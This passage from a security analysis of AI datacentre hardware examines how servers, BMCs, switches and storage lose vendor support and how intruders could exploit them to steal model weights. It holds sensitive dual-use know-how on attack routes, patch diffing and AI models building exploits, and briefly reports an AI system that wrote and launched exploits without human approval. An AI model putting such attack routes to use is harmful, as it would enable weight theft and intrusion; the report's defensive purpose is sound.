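The slowdown raises the unsupported share of the fleet, not the number of unsupported servers. The owner would have had 32,000 of them in year 11 either way, because they are the ones bought in year 6. With continued doubling, they would have been 1.6% of a fleet of about two million. With the slowdown, the share rises slowly at first and then nearly doubles in each of the last two years, so an owner who looked only at years 7 and 8 could easily conclude that there was no problem.

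The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before NVIDIA's next generation. Growth in the number of GPUs slowed much more sharply in 2025.

The very large number of GPUs bought in 2024 will turn five in 2029 and six in 2030. If purchases stay near their 2025 level, these GPUs will make up a much larger share of the fleet in their sixth year than A100s do now. Whether they are in unsupported servers by then depends on when each manufacturer stops selling the server model.

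### Which old machines can hold large weights?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB of GPU memory. The table shows how many eight-GPU servers that takes, not counting memory for users' requests.

| Eight GPUs of this type | Total GPU memory | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | 256 GB | 4 |
| A100, 40 GB | 320 GB | 4 |
| A100, 80 GB | 640 GB | 2 |
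| H100, 80 GB | 640 GB | 2 |
| H200, 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 1 |

A newer server can't necessarily hold a larger model. An H100 server has the same GPU memory as the larger DGX A100, so neither can hold this model alone unless its precision is reduced. At half a byte per parameter, the model needs only 500 GB and fits on either server, though it may give slightly worse answers. At two bytes, it needs 2,000 GB, or four servers.

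Owners can split a model that is too large for one server. One common method puts the first half of the model's layers on one server, which sends its intermediate results over the network to a second server that holds the other half. An intruder who breaks into one server gets only half of the weights from its GPUs, which is of little use alone. But splitting is weak protection, because the two servers usually run identical firmware, and an exploit that works on one will probably work on the other.

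Splitting a model across old servers is also slow, so an owner with newer GPUs will normally run the largest models on those and smaller ones on the old servers.

The DGX A100's drives, however, can hold about 30 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Operators often copy weights to local drives so that a server can restart quickly, and an intruder could take a complete copy from those drives even if the server's GPUs load only half of the model. The owner can reduce this risk by storing on each server only the part of the model it needs.

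### Switches, storage and management servers

The equipment around the GPUs has no comparable memory limit. An intruder who controls a switch can copy unencrypted weights whenever a server loads them from storage. At 200 Gb/s, the speed of a typical A100 network, transferring 1,000 GB takes about 40 seconds.

A storage server may be a better target than any GPU server because it often holds complete copies of several models, including unreleased ones and checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training). If the owner installs new GPUs but keeps the old storage, the newest model may be stored on the oldest equipment in the cluster.

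Management servers may never hold weights, but they install software, start jobs and log in to other machines' BMCs. An intruder who controls one can use those permissions to reach servers that do hold weights, even if every GPU server is fully patched. Management servers do little computing, so their owners have no performance reason to replace them.

The share of unsupported machines is a poor measure of risk for this equipment, because one device may serve hundreds of GPU servers. If a cluster has 200 GPU servers and two management servers, one unsupported management server makes up only about 0.5% of the machines, but an intruder who compromises it may be able to reach all of them.

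### The likely range

Almost all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs in use should have a supported driver until at least June 2028, when NVIDIA stops issuing fixes for the V100. Until then, probably well under 1% will lack one. This estimate is fairly reliable because it uses NVIDIA's own dates, but it doesn't count GPUs whose owners fail to install the fixes.

The server around the GPU is the larger source of uncertainty. The fleet model assumes that every buyer gets the same length of support, but under NVIDIA's five-year rule, only late buyers are left running servers without support. For a DGX A100 kept for six years, these are mostly buyers from 2023. By Epoch's estimates, NVIDIA sold about 286,000 A100s and A800s (the version for China) that year, or 28% of those sold since the start of 2022. The DGX A100 in the example is among the last in this group.

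If NVIDIA's terms applied to every A100 server, those 286,000 GPUs would all become unsupported when service ended in January 2029. They would make up about 1.2% of NVIDIA GPUs still in service if the company's total sales continued at the 2025 rate until then, and a smaller share if sales were higher.

If every server maker instead used Cisco's standard terms, security fixes would end in January 2027, while A100s bought from 2021 onwards were still running. The 1.02 million A100s sold since 2022 would be about 7% of the NVIDIA GPUs in service. Adding those sold in 2021 would raise that share, and early retirements would lower it.

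Probably 1% to 7% of GPUs will therefore be in servers without promised firmware fixes at some point between 2027 and early 2029. Confidence in this estimate is moderate at best, because the mix of server makers is unknown and keeping servers longer than six years would leave more old machines in use.

The largest developers are probably near the bottom of this range. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 was about 11% of its end-2025 capacity by electrical power and 6% by computing power, and most of those older machines are probably still supported. But OpenAI could also have rented old machines later, so these percentages are not firm limits. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, whose first GPUs had been running since September 2024 and were already partway through their support.

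The range also leaves out chips that Google and Amazon design and run themselves. Amazon's Trainium2 chips may have made up more than half of Anthropic's capacity by power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Amazon decides how long to support that equipment, so an outside vendor's end-of-support date doesn't show when fixes will stop.

The evidence is much weaker for switches, storage and management servers. Sales estimates for AI chips don't cover them, so the fleet model can only illustrate the possibilities. If these devices run for eight years, have five years of support and their number grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, about 10% are unsupported. With three years of support, 27% are. Between 10% and 25% seems plausible, but confidence is low because the service life and growth rate are both assumptions.

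The share of clusters with at least one unsupported device could be much higher than the share of devices that are unsupported. If a cluster has 20 devices and each has a 10% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 88%. That assumes the devices' ages are unrelated. If the owner bought them all together, they would tend to lose support together, and the chance would be closer to 10%. Most clusters probably fall somewhere in between, with a higher chance where the owner has replaced the GPUs but kept the old network or storage equipment.

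## What does faster exploit development change for old equipment?

Faster exploit development hurts supported equipment more than unsupported equipment. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a machine. If attackers can build one in a day instead of two months, owners have much less time to install the vendor's fix. An unsupported server gets no fix and stays exposed until its owner retires it, so an exploit that arrives two months sooner adds little to the time it is exposed. Old equipment suffers more from two related changes. People are finding more flaws, and exploits are taking less work to build, which makes rarer products worth attacking.

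### How soon do attacks follow disclosure?

Published figures disagree, mostly because they measure different things. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier years. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a list of exploited vulnerabilities from VulnCheck, a security company, and Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* gives the 2024 figure. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from NIST and two universities, uses a similar list from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The last row comes from the Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026).

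| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: mean time to exploit | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
| VulnCheck: share exploited by the day of publication | 23.6% in 2024, 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in early 2026 |
| CISA: median time from publication to listing, if within 90 days | 2 to 5 days, 2022 to 2025 | 2 to 5 days in 2026 |
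| Zero Day Clock: average time from disclosure to exploitation | One week in 2025 | One day in 2026 |

Mandiant's mean is negative because attackers often exploit a flaw before the vendor releases a patch. A few flaws exploited months before a patch can pull the mean below zero even if most attacks come later. The CISA figure excludes flaws listed more than 90 days after publication, so it omits the long waits that raise VulnCheck's median.

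Attackers were already fast before AI could have helped them much. Lbath and colleagues point out that Mandiant's mean time to exploit had fallen to five days by 2023, when AI systems were not yet finding vulnerabilities in real software. They find no noticeable change since then in the time from disclosure to a listed attack. By contrast, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. VulnCheck's figures partly support both views. The median time to exploitation fell by a third, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, similar to 2024 and 2025.

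### What can AI systems build?

When a vendor publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the changes usually point to the flaw. This work used to take a specialist days or weeks. In the most detailed test, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), the AI developer Anthropic gave several models recent security patches and measured how many they could turn into exploits. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

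| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Source code available | Yes | No |
| Flaws Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8, the next best | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. For comparison, the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Mandiant found in 2020 that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

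Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Owners who postpone a patch because the vendor rates exploitation as unlikely may therefore need to reconsider.

A developer ran these tests on its own model under favourable conditions. The researchers turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models and tested Firefox's engine outside the full browser. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run code on the machine. A real attack also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

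Independent evidence supports the general result. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) cite the model's ability to build exploits as a main reason Anthropic restricted it. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities the model reported and confirmed 90.6%.

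Restricting access to one model delays the spread of similar exploit-building ability by only months. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, on a set of browser flaws. GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. It came out four months after Mythos Preview reached partners. Lbath and colleagues find that downloadable models trail restricted ones by about eight months on twelve security benchmarks. They cite shorter estimates of four to seven months from Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

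Attackers have begun to use AI systems to develop exploits. In August 2026, an attacker started building exploits for PaperCut, a print management program, four days after a security advisory and broke into a victim in under four hours. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that the security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victim organisations. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of them. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* describes another system that compared web applications before and after patches, wrote exploits and launched them without human approval. Google didn't show that all of the system's exploits worked.

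### How much of this evidence concerns firmware?

Almost none of the evidence on faster exploit development directly concerns server firmware. Xiao and colleagues tested a browser engine and an operating system, and the attacks that Google and GreyNoise found were against web applications and print-management software. Lbath and colleagues include firmware in the scope of their review, but they measure time to fix using general advisories and Chrome's bug tracker, so their result doesn't show how quickly server makers fix firmware.

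The results probably carry over in part, because firmware, like the Windows kernel, usually reaches owners as compiled code without source. AMI doesn't encrypt its MegaRAC firmware for BMCs, which makes exploits easier to develop, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. BMCs also contain many open-source libraries, and AI systems already find flaws in open-source code.

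The $2,000 figure from the Windows test is a poor guide to the cost of a BMC exploit. The test gave the models a running copy of the exact system to attack, a clear signal whenever it crashed, and a list of function names for the old and new code. Someone attacking a BMC would have to buy the hardware or emulate it, and would probably have fewer clues about the code. Both kinds of exploit are likely to get cheaper as models improve.

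### Speed and the length of exposure

A machine is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the owner installs a fix or retires the machine. Suppose one owner fixes a supported server 90 days after the flaw becomes public, while another has an unsupported server with 548 days left before retirement. The DGX A100 would lack support for about that long if NVIDIA's service ended in mid-2028, the earlier of its two likely end dates.

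| | Exploit takes 60 days | Exploit takes 1 day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported server, patched after 90 days | 30 days exposed | 89 days exposed | About triple |
| Unsupported server, retired after 548 days | 488 days exposed | 547 days exposed | 12% more |

Both servers are exposed for 59 more days, but the unsupported one was already exposed for so long that this makes little difference.

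The 12% applies to a flaw that becomes public on the first day without support. A flaw that becomes public later leaves less time before retirement, so faster exploit development increases exposure by a larger percentage. If flaws appear evenly over the 548 days, the average exposure per flaw rises from 217 days to 273, or 26%. For a flaw that appears 90 days before retirement, the result is the same as for the supported server.

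The owner of the supported server can also respond by patching faster. If they install the fix after ten days instead of 90, the one-day exploit leaves them exposed for only nine days. But firmware vendors often don't have a fix ready, and some fixes for the DGX A100 took months or years to arrive. Until a late fix arrives, a supported server remains unpatched, just like an unsupported one.

### More flaws and cheaper exploits

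An unsupported server is safe from this kind of attack only if nobody finds a usable flaw in it before it retires. A usable flaw here means one that attackers can reach and have an exploit for. If such flaws appear at an average rate of r a year over t years, the chance of at least one is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rt)

The formula assumes that flaws arrive independently and at a constant average rate. The table applies it to three support gaps: the DGX A100's likely gap of one year, the longer estimate of a year and a half, and the three years it would have under Cisco's standard terms.

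| Usable flaws a year | 1-year gap | 1.5-year gap | 3-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 53% | 78% |
| 1 | 63% | 78% | 95% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% | 99.8% |

At 0.2 flaws a year, the owner has about a one in four chance of facing at least one during a gap of a year and a half. At two a year, the chance rises to about nineteen in twenty. This increase matters far more than the 12% from faster exploit development.

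Real flaws don't arrive independently, because a researcher who studies one BMC often finds several at once, as NVIDIA's testers did with AMI's firmware. If the two flaws a year came in batches of four, a batch would arrive every two years on average, and the chance of at least one flaw in a year and a half would be 53% instead of 95%. But an owner who did get a batch would have four flaws to deal with.

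How often usable flaws appear depends on how many flaws people find and what share attackers turn into exploits. The number found is rising quickly. Organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, about 2.3 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Between July and October, organisations also reported 6 to 11 times as many severe bugs at least ten years old per month as in 2025. That should worry owners of old equipment, because a bug that has survived for ten years may be in every version of a library that a server's maker ever used. However, researchers know the age of only a small share of bugs outside the Linux kernel.

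Exploitation has grown much more slowly than vulnerability publication. According to Garrity, CVE publications rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while known exploited vulnerabilities rose 10%. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. If exploitation kept growing by 10% every six months, a tenfold rise would take about twelve years, so a jump from 0.2 flaws a year to two by 2029 is a pessimistic scenario. Doubling to 0.4 seems more plausible, and would raise the chance of at least one such flaw in a year and a half from 26% to 45%. The published counts could miss attacks on firmware, because few owners monitor it.

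Cheaper exploits could raise the rate of exploitation faster for rare products than for common ones. Suppose a criminal expects to make $500 on average from each organisation that runs a certain server. An exploit that takes $40,000 of expert time covers its cost only if at least 80 organisations run the server. If the cost falls to $2,000, four are enough. Rarity alone would no longer protect an old server model.

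This argument applies less to the clusters with the most valuable weights. A government that wants a model worth tens of millions of dollars could already afford $40,000 for an exploit. But it may have been short of experts, and an AI system would let it examine every old device in a cluster instead of only the most promising ones. For that government, the number of available flaws probably matters more than the price of each exploit.

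### How a fix for a new product exposes an old one

Attackers can learn about a flaw in an unsupported product from a fix for a supported one, because manufacturers reuse code between generations and many use AMI's firmware. If NVIDIA fixes a flaw in the BMC firmware of a newer server, an attacker can compare the firmware before and after the fix to find the flaw, then check whether an older server has the same code. If it does, an exploit for the newer server may need only small changes to work on the older one.

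A patch for a newer server could easily expose the DGX A100, which shared a serious BMC flaw with the DGX H100 while NVIDIA still supported both. If researchers found another shared flaw in February 2029, NVIDIA would probably fix it only in the H100. Attackers could then use the published fix to find the flaw in the A100, leaving its owner worse off than if nobody had found it.

Vague release notes, such as the ones NVIDIA writes for its network cards, may do little to slow attackers down. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about.

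Researchers also plan to publish flaws sooner. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, currently gives vendors 90 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic is moving to 30 days for the most serious flaws. Earlier publication helps owners if it makes vendors work faster. But Lbath and colleagues find that the median time from report to fix in one large disclosure programme has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Flaws in unsupported equipment will also become public sooner, but its owners have no prospect of a fix.

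### Attacks on unsupported devices and BMCs

The strongest official evidence of attacks on unsupported equipment concerns edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US agencies CISA and the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that state-backed intruders exploit unsupported firewalls, routers and similar devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data. It also warns that intruders can move from these devices to modern, supported systems. The fact sheet doesn't give the number of cases the agencies know of, and it doesn't cover equipment inside the network, such as BMCs and the switches between GPU servers.

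Attackers have also exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware that lets them bypass the login remotely. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and could let an attacker take over the server, change its firmware or damage the mainboard, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, found it while studying the fixes for a similar flaw from 2023.

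| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | Public disclosure; AMI releases patches the same month |
| 25 June 2025 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| 16 July 2025 | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue 106 days after disclosure (CISA, 2025; disclosure date from Censys' *July 2 Advisory*), although the attacks must have started before that. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes it as the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue. An owner who patched 90 days after disclosure would have finished about two weeks before the listing, if the server's maker had released its own version of AMI's fix by then.

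CISA required agencies to stop using the product if no mitigation was available, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. SecurityWeek lists products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as affected. The DGX A100's BMC also runs AMI firmware, but that alone doesn't show that it had this flaw.

The listing shows that someone attacked BMCs through this flaw, but not how often or how successfully. Daily Security Review reports that more than 1,000 of these BMCs were reachable from the internet. In a well-run AI cluster, the BMCs are on a separate internal network, where an outsider can't connect to them directly.

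### Would an intruder bother with internal firmware?

Some security teams would give old BMCs and switches low priority, because an intruder has to get inside the network before attacking them and can usually find an easier way to steal data. For example, an intruder who steals the password of an engineer with access to the weights can copy the weights without touching any firmware. Mandiant's investigations support this ranking. According to Kutscher, intruders in 2025 first got in through an exploit in 32% of cases, deceptive phone calls in 11%, an earlier break-in by someone else in 10% and email phishing in 6%.

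These figures describe the average victim, but the owner of valuable weights should be better defended than average. Such an owner will usually block the common routes of attack first, with stronger logins, fewer people who can read the weights, and limits on how much data can leave. The other routes then make up a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose ordinary methods account for 95% of the risk and old firmware for 5%. If the owner removes nine-tenths of the ordinary risk, 9.5 points of ordinary risk and 5 points of firmware risk remain. The total has fallen by about 85%, but firmware now accounts for about a third of what is left. Its share could grow further if determined intruders switch to attacking old firmware.

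Skilled intruders also attack devices inside a network once they get in. Mandiant found espionage groups targeting core network equipment as well as edge devices, because ordinary security software doesn't run on them. The groups used the devices' own packet-capture functions to copy data and passwords in transit. One of their tools stayed in victims' networks for nearly 400 days and often survived clean-up efforts. Intruders could use the same method on an old switch that carries unencrypted weights, although Kutscher describes no theft of model weights.

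The objection is right that most owners should secure passwords and access before replacing old hardware. If a stolen password is enough to copy the weights, replacing an old BMC will not help much. A developer that has already secured both and expects attacks from governments has much more reason to worry about unsupported firmware, particularly if its BMCs and switches are not well isolated.

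## Can an owner keep hardware secure after the vendor stops?

An owner can keep old hardware running after the vendor stops supporting it, but can usually repair only a small part of its code. On the DGX A100, that part is the GPU driver code that runs in the Linux kernel. The BMC, BIOS and network cards normally reject firmware that their makers haven't signed, so the owner has to limit what an intruder could reach or take valuable weights off the machine.

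### Paid extensions and third-party maintenance

Maintenance firms sell contracts for machines that the manufacturer no longer services. Procurri's *NVIDIA End of Service Life* and Park Place Technologies' *NVIDIA End Of Life List* offer cover for the DGX-1 and DGX-2 beyond June 2023, the date they list for the end of NVIDIA's service. Park Place claims its contracts cost 30% to 40% less than NVIDIA's. Park Place Technologies (2026) has since expanded its service for GPU servers, and says it has supported more than 24,000 servers and 76,000 GPUs.

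These contracts mostly buy spare parts and repair. Park Place Technologies' *Service Description* (2024) excludes "software or firmware service (including upgrades and patches)" unless the customer orders it separately. Even a separate order is unlikely to produce a new fix, because a maintenance firm normally has neither the manufacturer's source code nor its signing key. If a repair involves firmware, Park Place supplies the part with whatever version the customer is entitled to. This returns the machine to its state before the failure, including any known flaws. These terms applied until November 2025, according to Park Place Technologies' *Customer Contracting*, and the company has revised them several times since.

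Under the 2024 terms, failed parts become Park Place's property unless the customer identifies them as containing proprietary data. An owner who forgets to do this for a broken drive could hand over a copy of a model's weights.

Maintenance firms acknowledge the gap in updates. Service Express advises Cisco customers who need restricted updates to stay with Cisco. Park Place Technologies' *Unrivalled Third Party Hardware Support* suggests keeping the manufacturer's smallest support package for software updates and buying the rest from Park Place. This works only while the manufacturer still issues updates. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2024) asks maintenance firms to state in each proposal who will obtain and install firmware updates, which is worth settling in any maintenance contract.

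Extended support from manufacturers can also exclude software fixes. Cisco's *Extended Support for Software Subscriptions* covers software past its last day of support but provides no patches or security releases. NVIDIA's extended warranty for ConnectX network cards covers the replacement of broken cards but not software support. However, NVIDIA makes exceptions to its usual software maintenance terms in individual contracts, so a very large customer might be able to negotiate a longer period of fixes.

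An owner can easily mistake access to old firmware for continuing support. Supermicro, which makes GPU servers, keeps firmware available for at least eight years after it announces a product's end of life, but promises security support for only the first three, and only for flaws rated high or critical. If it announced a server's end of life in January 2024, the owner could download firmware until at least January 2032 but would have no promise of new security fixes after January 2027.

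In *Software End of Life*, Cisco promises fixes for critical vulnerabilities in selected products until the hardware's last day of support, two years longer than under its standard schedule.

NVIDIA's service contract for DGX systems also covers less than the company's general definition of "supported" suggests. *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) excludes software that NVIDIA supplied but did not develop, and offers only input on known bugs, not a commitment to fix them. The exclusion might cover the AMI code in the DGX A100's BMC. The service also ends when the machine changes owners, so the buyer of a used DGX does not inherit the remaining contract.

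### Repairing the GPU driver

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open kernel modules with every driver release, under licences that let owners change it and share the result. If a future driver branch dropped the A100, an owner could try to repair the last branch that supported it:

1. Compare the source code of a newer branch before and after NVIDIA fixed the flaw.
2. Make the same change in the older branch and build new kernel modules.
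3. Install the modules with the other driver files from the same older release, since NVIDIA requires the versions to match.

One company could do this work and publish the result for everyone else. The third step also limits what an owner can fix, because the other driver files include closed libraries and the firmware for the GPU System Processor. An owner can't repair a flaw in those files or copy a fix that changes both the kernel modules and the firmware.

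NVIDIA says the developers of Nouveau, the independent Linux driver for its GPUs, can use the published code as a reference. This shows that outsiders can work with the code. But Nouveau doesn't run CUDA programs, so it can't replace NVIDIA's driver on an AI server.

NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules support the A100 but not the V100, which will lose NVIDIA's driver fixes first. According to *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules*, the company had no plans to support GPUs older than its Turing generation when it released the code in 2022.

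An owner can also stop using the GPU System Processor's firmware if it has a flaw. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes a driver setting that disables the firmware and returns its work to the host. The setting works only with the proprietary kernel modules, because the open ones need the firmware. The DGX A100's owner could therefore avoid the closed firmware or use kernel modules they can repair, but not both at once.

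NVIDIA's DGX service covers only unmodified products, so an owner who installs a home-made driver fix during the contract could lose help with related problems. That risk ends when the service does, in about January 2029.

### Open firmware and SONiC

Open code also exists for the BIOS, the BMC and Ethernet switches, but mostly for machines whose makers planned for it.

The server maker Wiwynn and the firmware company 9elements have offered open BIOS firmware on a server called Delta Lake, according to coreboot's *OCP Delta Lake*. The open-source program coreboot starts the hardware, and a small Linux system called LinuxBoot then loads the main operating system. The firmware also includes FSP, a closed Intel component that sets up the processor and memory. An owner can fix a flaw in coreboot but needs Intel to fix one in FSP.

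OpenBMC does the same job as AMI's BMC firmware. Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the project in 2018. If a machine accepts its owner's builds, the owner can replace an outdated library such as Expat without waiting for a vendor. A product based on OpenBMC may not allow this, because the manufacturer can still add closed code and restrict the machine to firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

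SONiC, which Microsoft created for its own datacentres, runs on Ethernet switches from several makers. An owner can repair its login service, routing programs and Linux kernel, but the software that controls the switch chip is usually a closed component from the chip's maker. SONiC doesn't run on InfiniBand switches, including the HDR switches in a typical A100 cluster. No comparable open firmware exists for ConnectX cards.

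### What does an owner need besides source code?

To keep hardware secure after the vendor ends support, an owner most needs to control the signing key. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018) defines the firmware's owner as whoever controls what a device may run, who need not be the buyer. By this definition, NVIDIA owns most of the firmware in a DGX A100, even after a customer buys the server.

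Open Compute Project's *OCP OSF Checklist (v1.1)*, published in 2020 by an industry group that shares datacentre hardware designs, turns this into requirements for open BIOS firmware. A compliant server has to meet these conditions:

- **Keys:** Owners can install their own signing key or receive the existing one, and change it later. Signing continues to work after the vendor's support ends.
- **Build tools:** One script fetches the code and builds the complete firmware. It also works offline once the owner has collected the necessary files.
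- **Documentation:** The vendor explains how to build and install the firmware and what it has tested.
- **Testing:** The server can restart from cold 100 times in a row without a problem.

The checklist allows some closed components and doesn't apply to BMCs, network cards or other devices. Buyers who care about those have to negotiate separate terms.

An owner also needs spare machines of the same model for testing firmware patches. A faulty BIOS can stop a server from starting, and faulty BMC firmware can run the fans too slowly to cool eight GPUs. Testing on a production server could do more harm than the security flaw being patched.

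Some manufacturers store the signing key in fuses inside the chip that nobody can reset once they are programmed. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains that this ties the device to one owner for life. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, avoids this with separate locked and unlocked states, and the owner is whoever may sign the chip's code.

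Hillier and Zhang, engineers at NVIDIA, have proposed a transfer scheme for Open Compute Project devices. The owner installs a key, and the device then runs only firmware with that owner's signature. Where the vendor also signs the firmware, the device requires both signatures. Owners can then block firmware they haven't approved, including old versions with known flaws, but can't install their own repairs. The developers of Caliptra, an open design for a security component inside larger chips, are building the scheme into it. The work comes too late for the DGX A100, whose chips date from 2020 or earlier.

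A vendor could solve this problem when support ends by releasing a final update that makes the hardware accept the owner's key. MITRE's *MID-025* recommends this kind of measure for devices that outlive their vendor's maintenance, but warns that attackers might use the same access. A sensible version would require someone to be physically present at the machine to install the first key. Buyers are most likely to get a vendor to promise such an update if they ask before paying for the hardware.

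### Hardware that cloud companies design themselves

A company that designs a device and controls its signing key can write a fix whenever it chooses, so another vendor's end date matters much less. Google designs its TPU accelerators, Amazon its Trainium accelerators and Nitro network cards, Microsoft its Maia accelerators, and Meta its own accelerators and switches.

Public documents show more about how these companies control firmware than about how long they maintain it. For example, Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes how Caliptra checks the firmware loaded into a chip and supports managing the device until the end of its life. A chip's owner can therefore have the technical means to keep updating it, but this doesn't show how long Microsoft will write fixes for a particular accelerator.

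The largest companies can probably afford to maintain old devices for longer than an outside vendor would. If a firmware team costs $2 million a year, an owner of 10,000 identical servers would pay $200 per server, but an owner with one DGX A100 would have to pay the whole amount. A large fleet also provides plenty of test machines.

But these companies can also decide to stop maintaining an old device, and customers may not find out. They still buy processors, memory and many of their switch chips from other companies, which can end support for those parts. An AI developer that rents such machines should ask the cloud company until what date it will fix new vulnerabilities, just as it would ask NVIDIA.

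### Isolating management interfaces

An owner who can't repair a BMC can make it harder to reach. The usual method is to put all BMCs on a separate network and let administrators in only through one closely monitored server. An intruder on the cluster's ordinary network then can't connect to a vulnerable BMC login page.

Isolating the hardware can reduce the risk considerably. At 0.4 usable flaws a year, the chance of at least one during a gap of a year and a half is 45%. If isolation puts two-thirds of those flaws out of reach, the chance falls to 18%. The two-thirds is only an assumption, and the true share depends on how many flaws an attacker could reach from inside the server.

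An intruder with administrator access to a host can often reach its BMC through internal connections, without using the management network. The network cards and the GPU board may offer another route. The monitored server also becomes an attractive target because it can reach every BMC, so it has to be among the newest and best-maintained machines in the cluster.

Isolation doesn't protect a network card that must read packets from other servers in the cluster, because an intruder who controls one server can send malicious packets to the cards in the rest. Splitting the cluster into smaller networks reduces the number of possible senders, but servers that work on the same model still have to communicate. Switches have the same problem, although the owner can isolate their login interfaces.

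### Verifying firmware at start-up

Start-up checks are meant to detect altered firmware. A security chip calculates a fingerprint of the code before the device runs it and sends a signed report to another server. That server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions and withholds the model weights if it isn't on the list. *Setting the Security Standard* (Lagar Cavilla, 2022) recommends fingerprinting configuration and debugging settings as well as the code, because an intruder could weaken a device without altering its code.

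The Open Compute Project warns cloud companies not to rely on such reports alone and wants devices themselves to block unauthorised code. Its example is a network card, because an owner can't easily tell whether the card still runs its maker's firmware.

Both methods miss flaws in genuine firmware. The Intel and Lenovo BMCs with the old lighttpd flaw would have passed, because their firmware was what the manufacturers had supplied. The checks also miss an attack that runs only in memory after start-up, although a restart should remove it. The checking code can also have a flaw, as AMD's microcode signature check did. If such a flaw is found after support ends, the owner may be unable to fix it.

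Start-up verification is therefore most useful against an intruder who wants to stay hidden for months, and does little to stop one who needs only a few minutes to copy a model.

### Encrypting weights

Encryption protects model weights on drives and while they travel between servers. If the host decrypts them only after they arrive, an intruder who controls a switch or storage server sees only unreadable data. This is the best way to protect weights that pass through old switches, which the owner may not be able to repair or isolate.

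Encryption protects model weights less well inside the server, because the GPU needs them in usable form and the host normally needs the key to decrypt them. An intruder who controls the BIOS or the driver can copy the weights from memory once the model is running. A BMC that can read the host's memory creates the same risk.

A compromised network card inside the server may also be able to read the decrypted weights directly. The owner can restrict which parts of memory the card can read, but the card still needs access to whatever it has to send. Encrypting the data on the host first is practical when a server loads a finished model once. In training, routing all GPU traffic through the host to encrypt it would remove much of the benefit of direct transfers.

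NVIDIA's Confidential Computing shields data in GPU memory from the host's administrator while the data is in use. It requires NVIDIA's open kernel modules. NVIDIA introduced the feature with the H100, so the DGX A100's owner can't use it. H100 owners still depend on signed GPU firmware to enforce the protection, and on NVIDIA to repair that firmware.

### Moving old machines to less sensitive work

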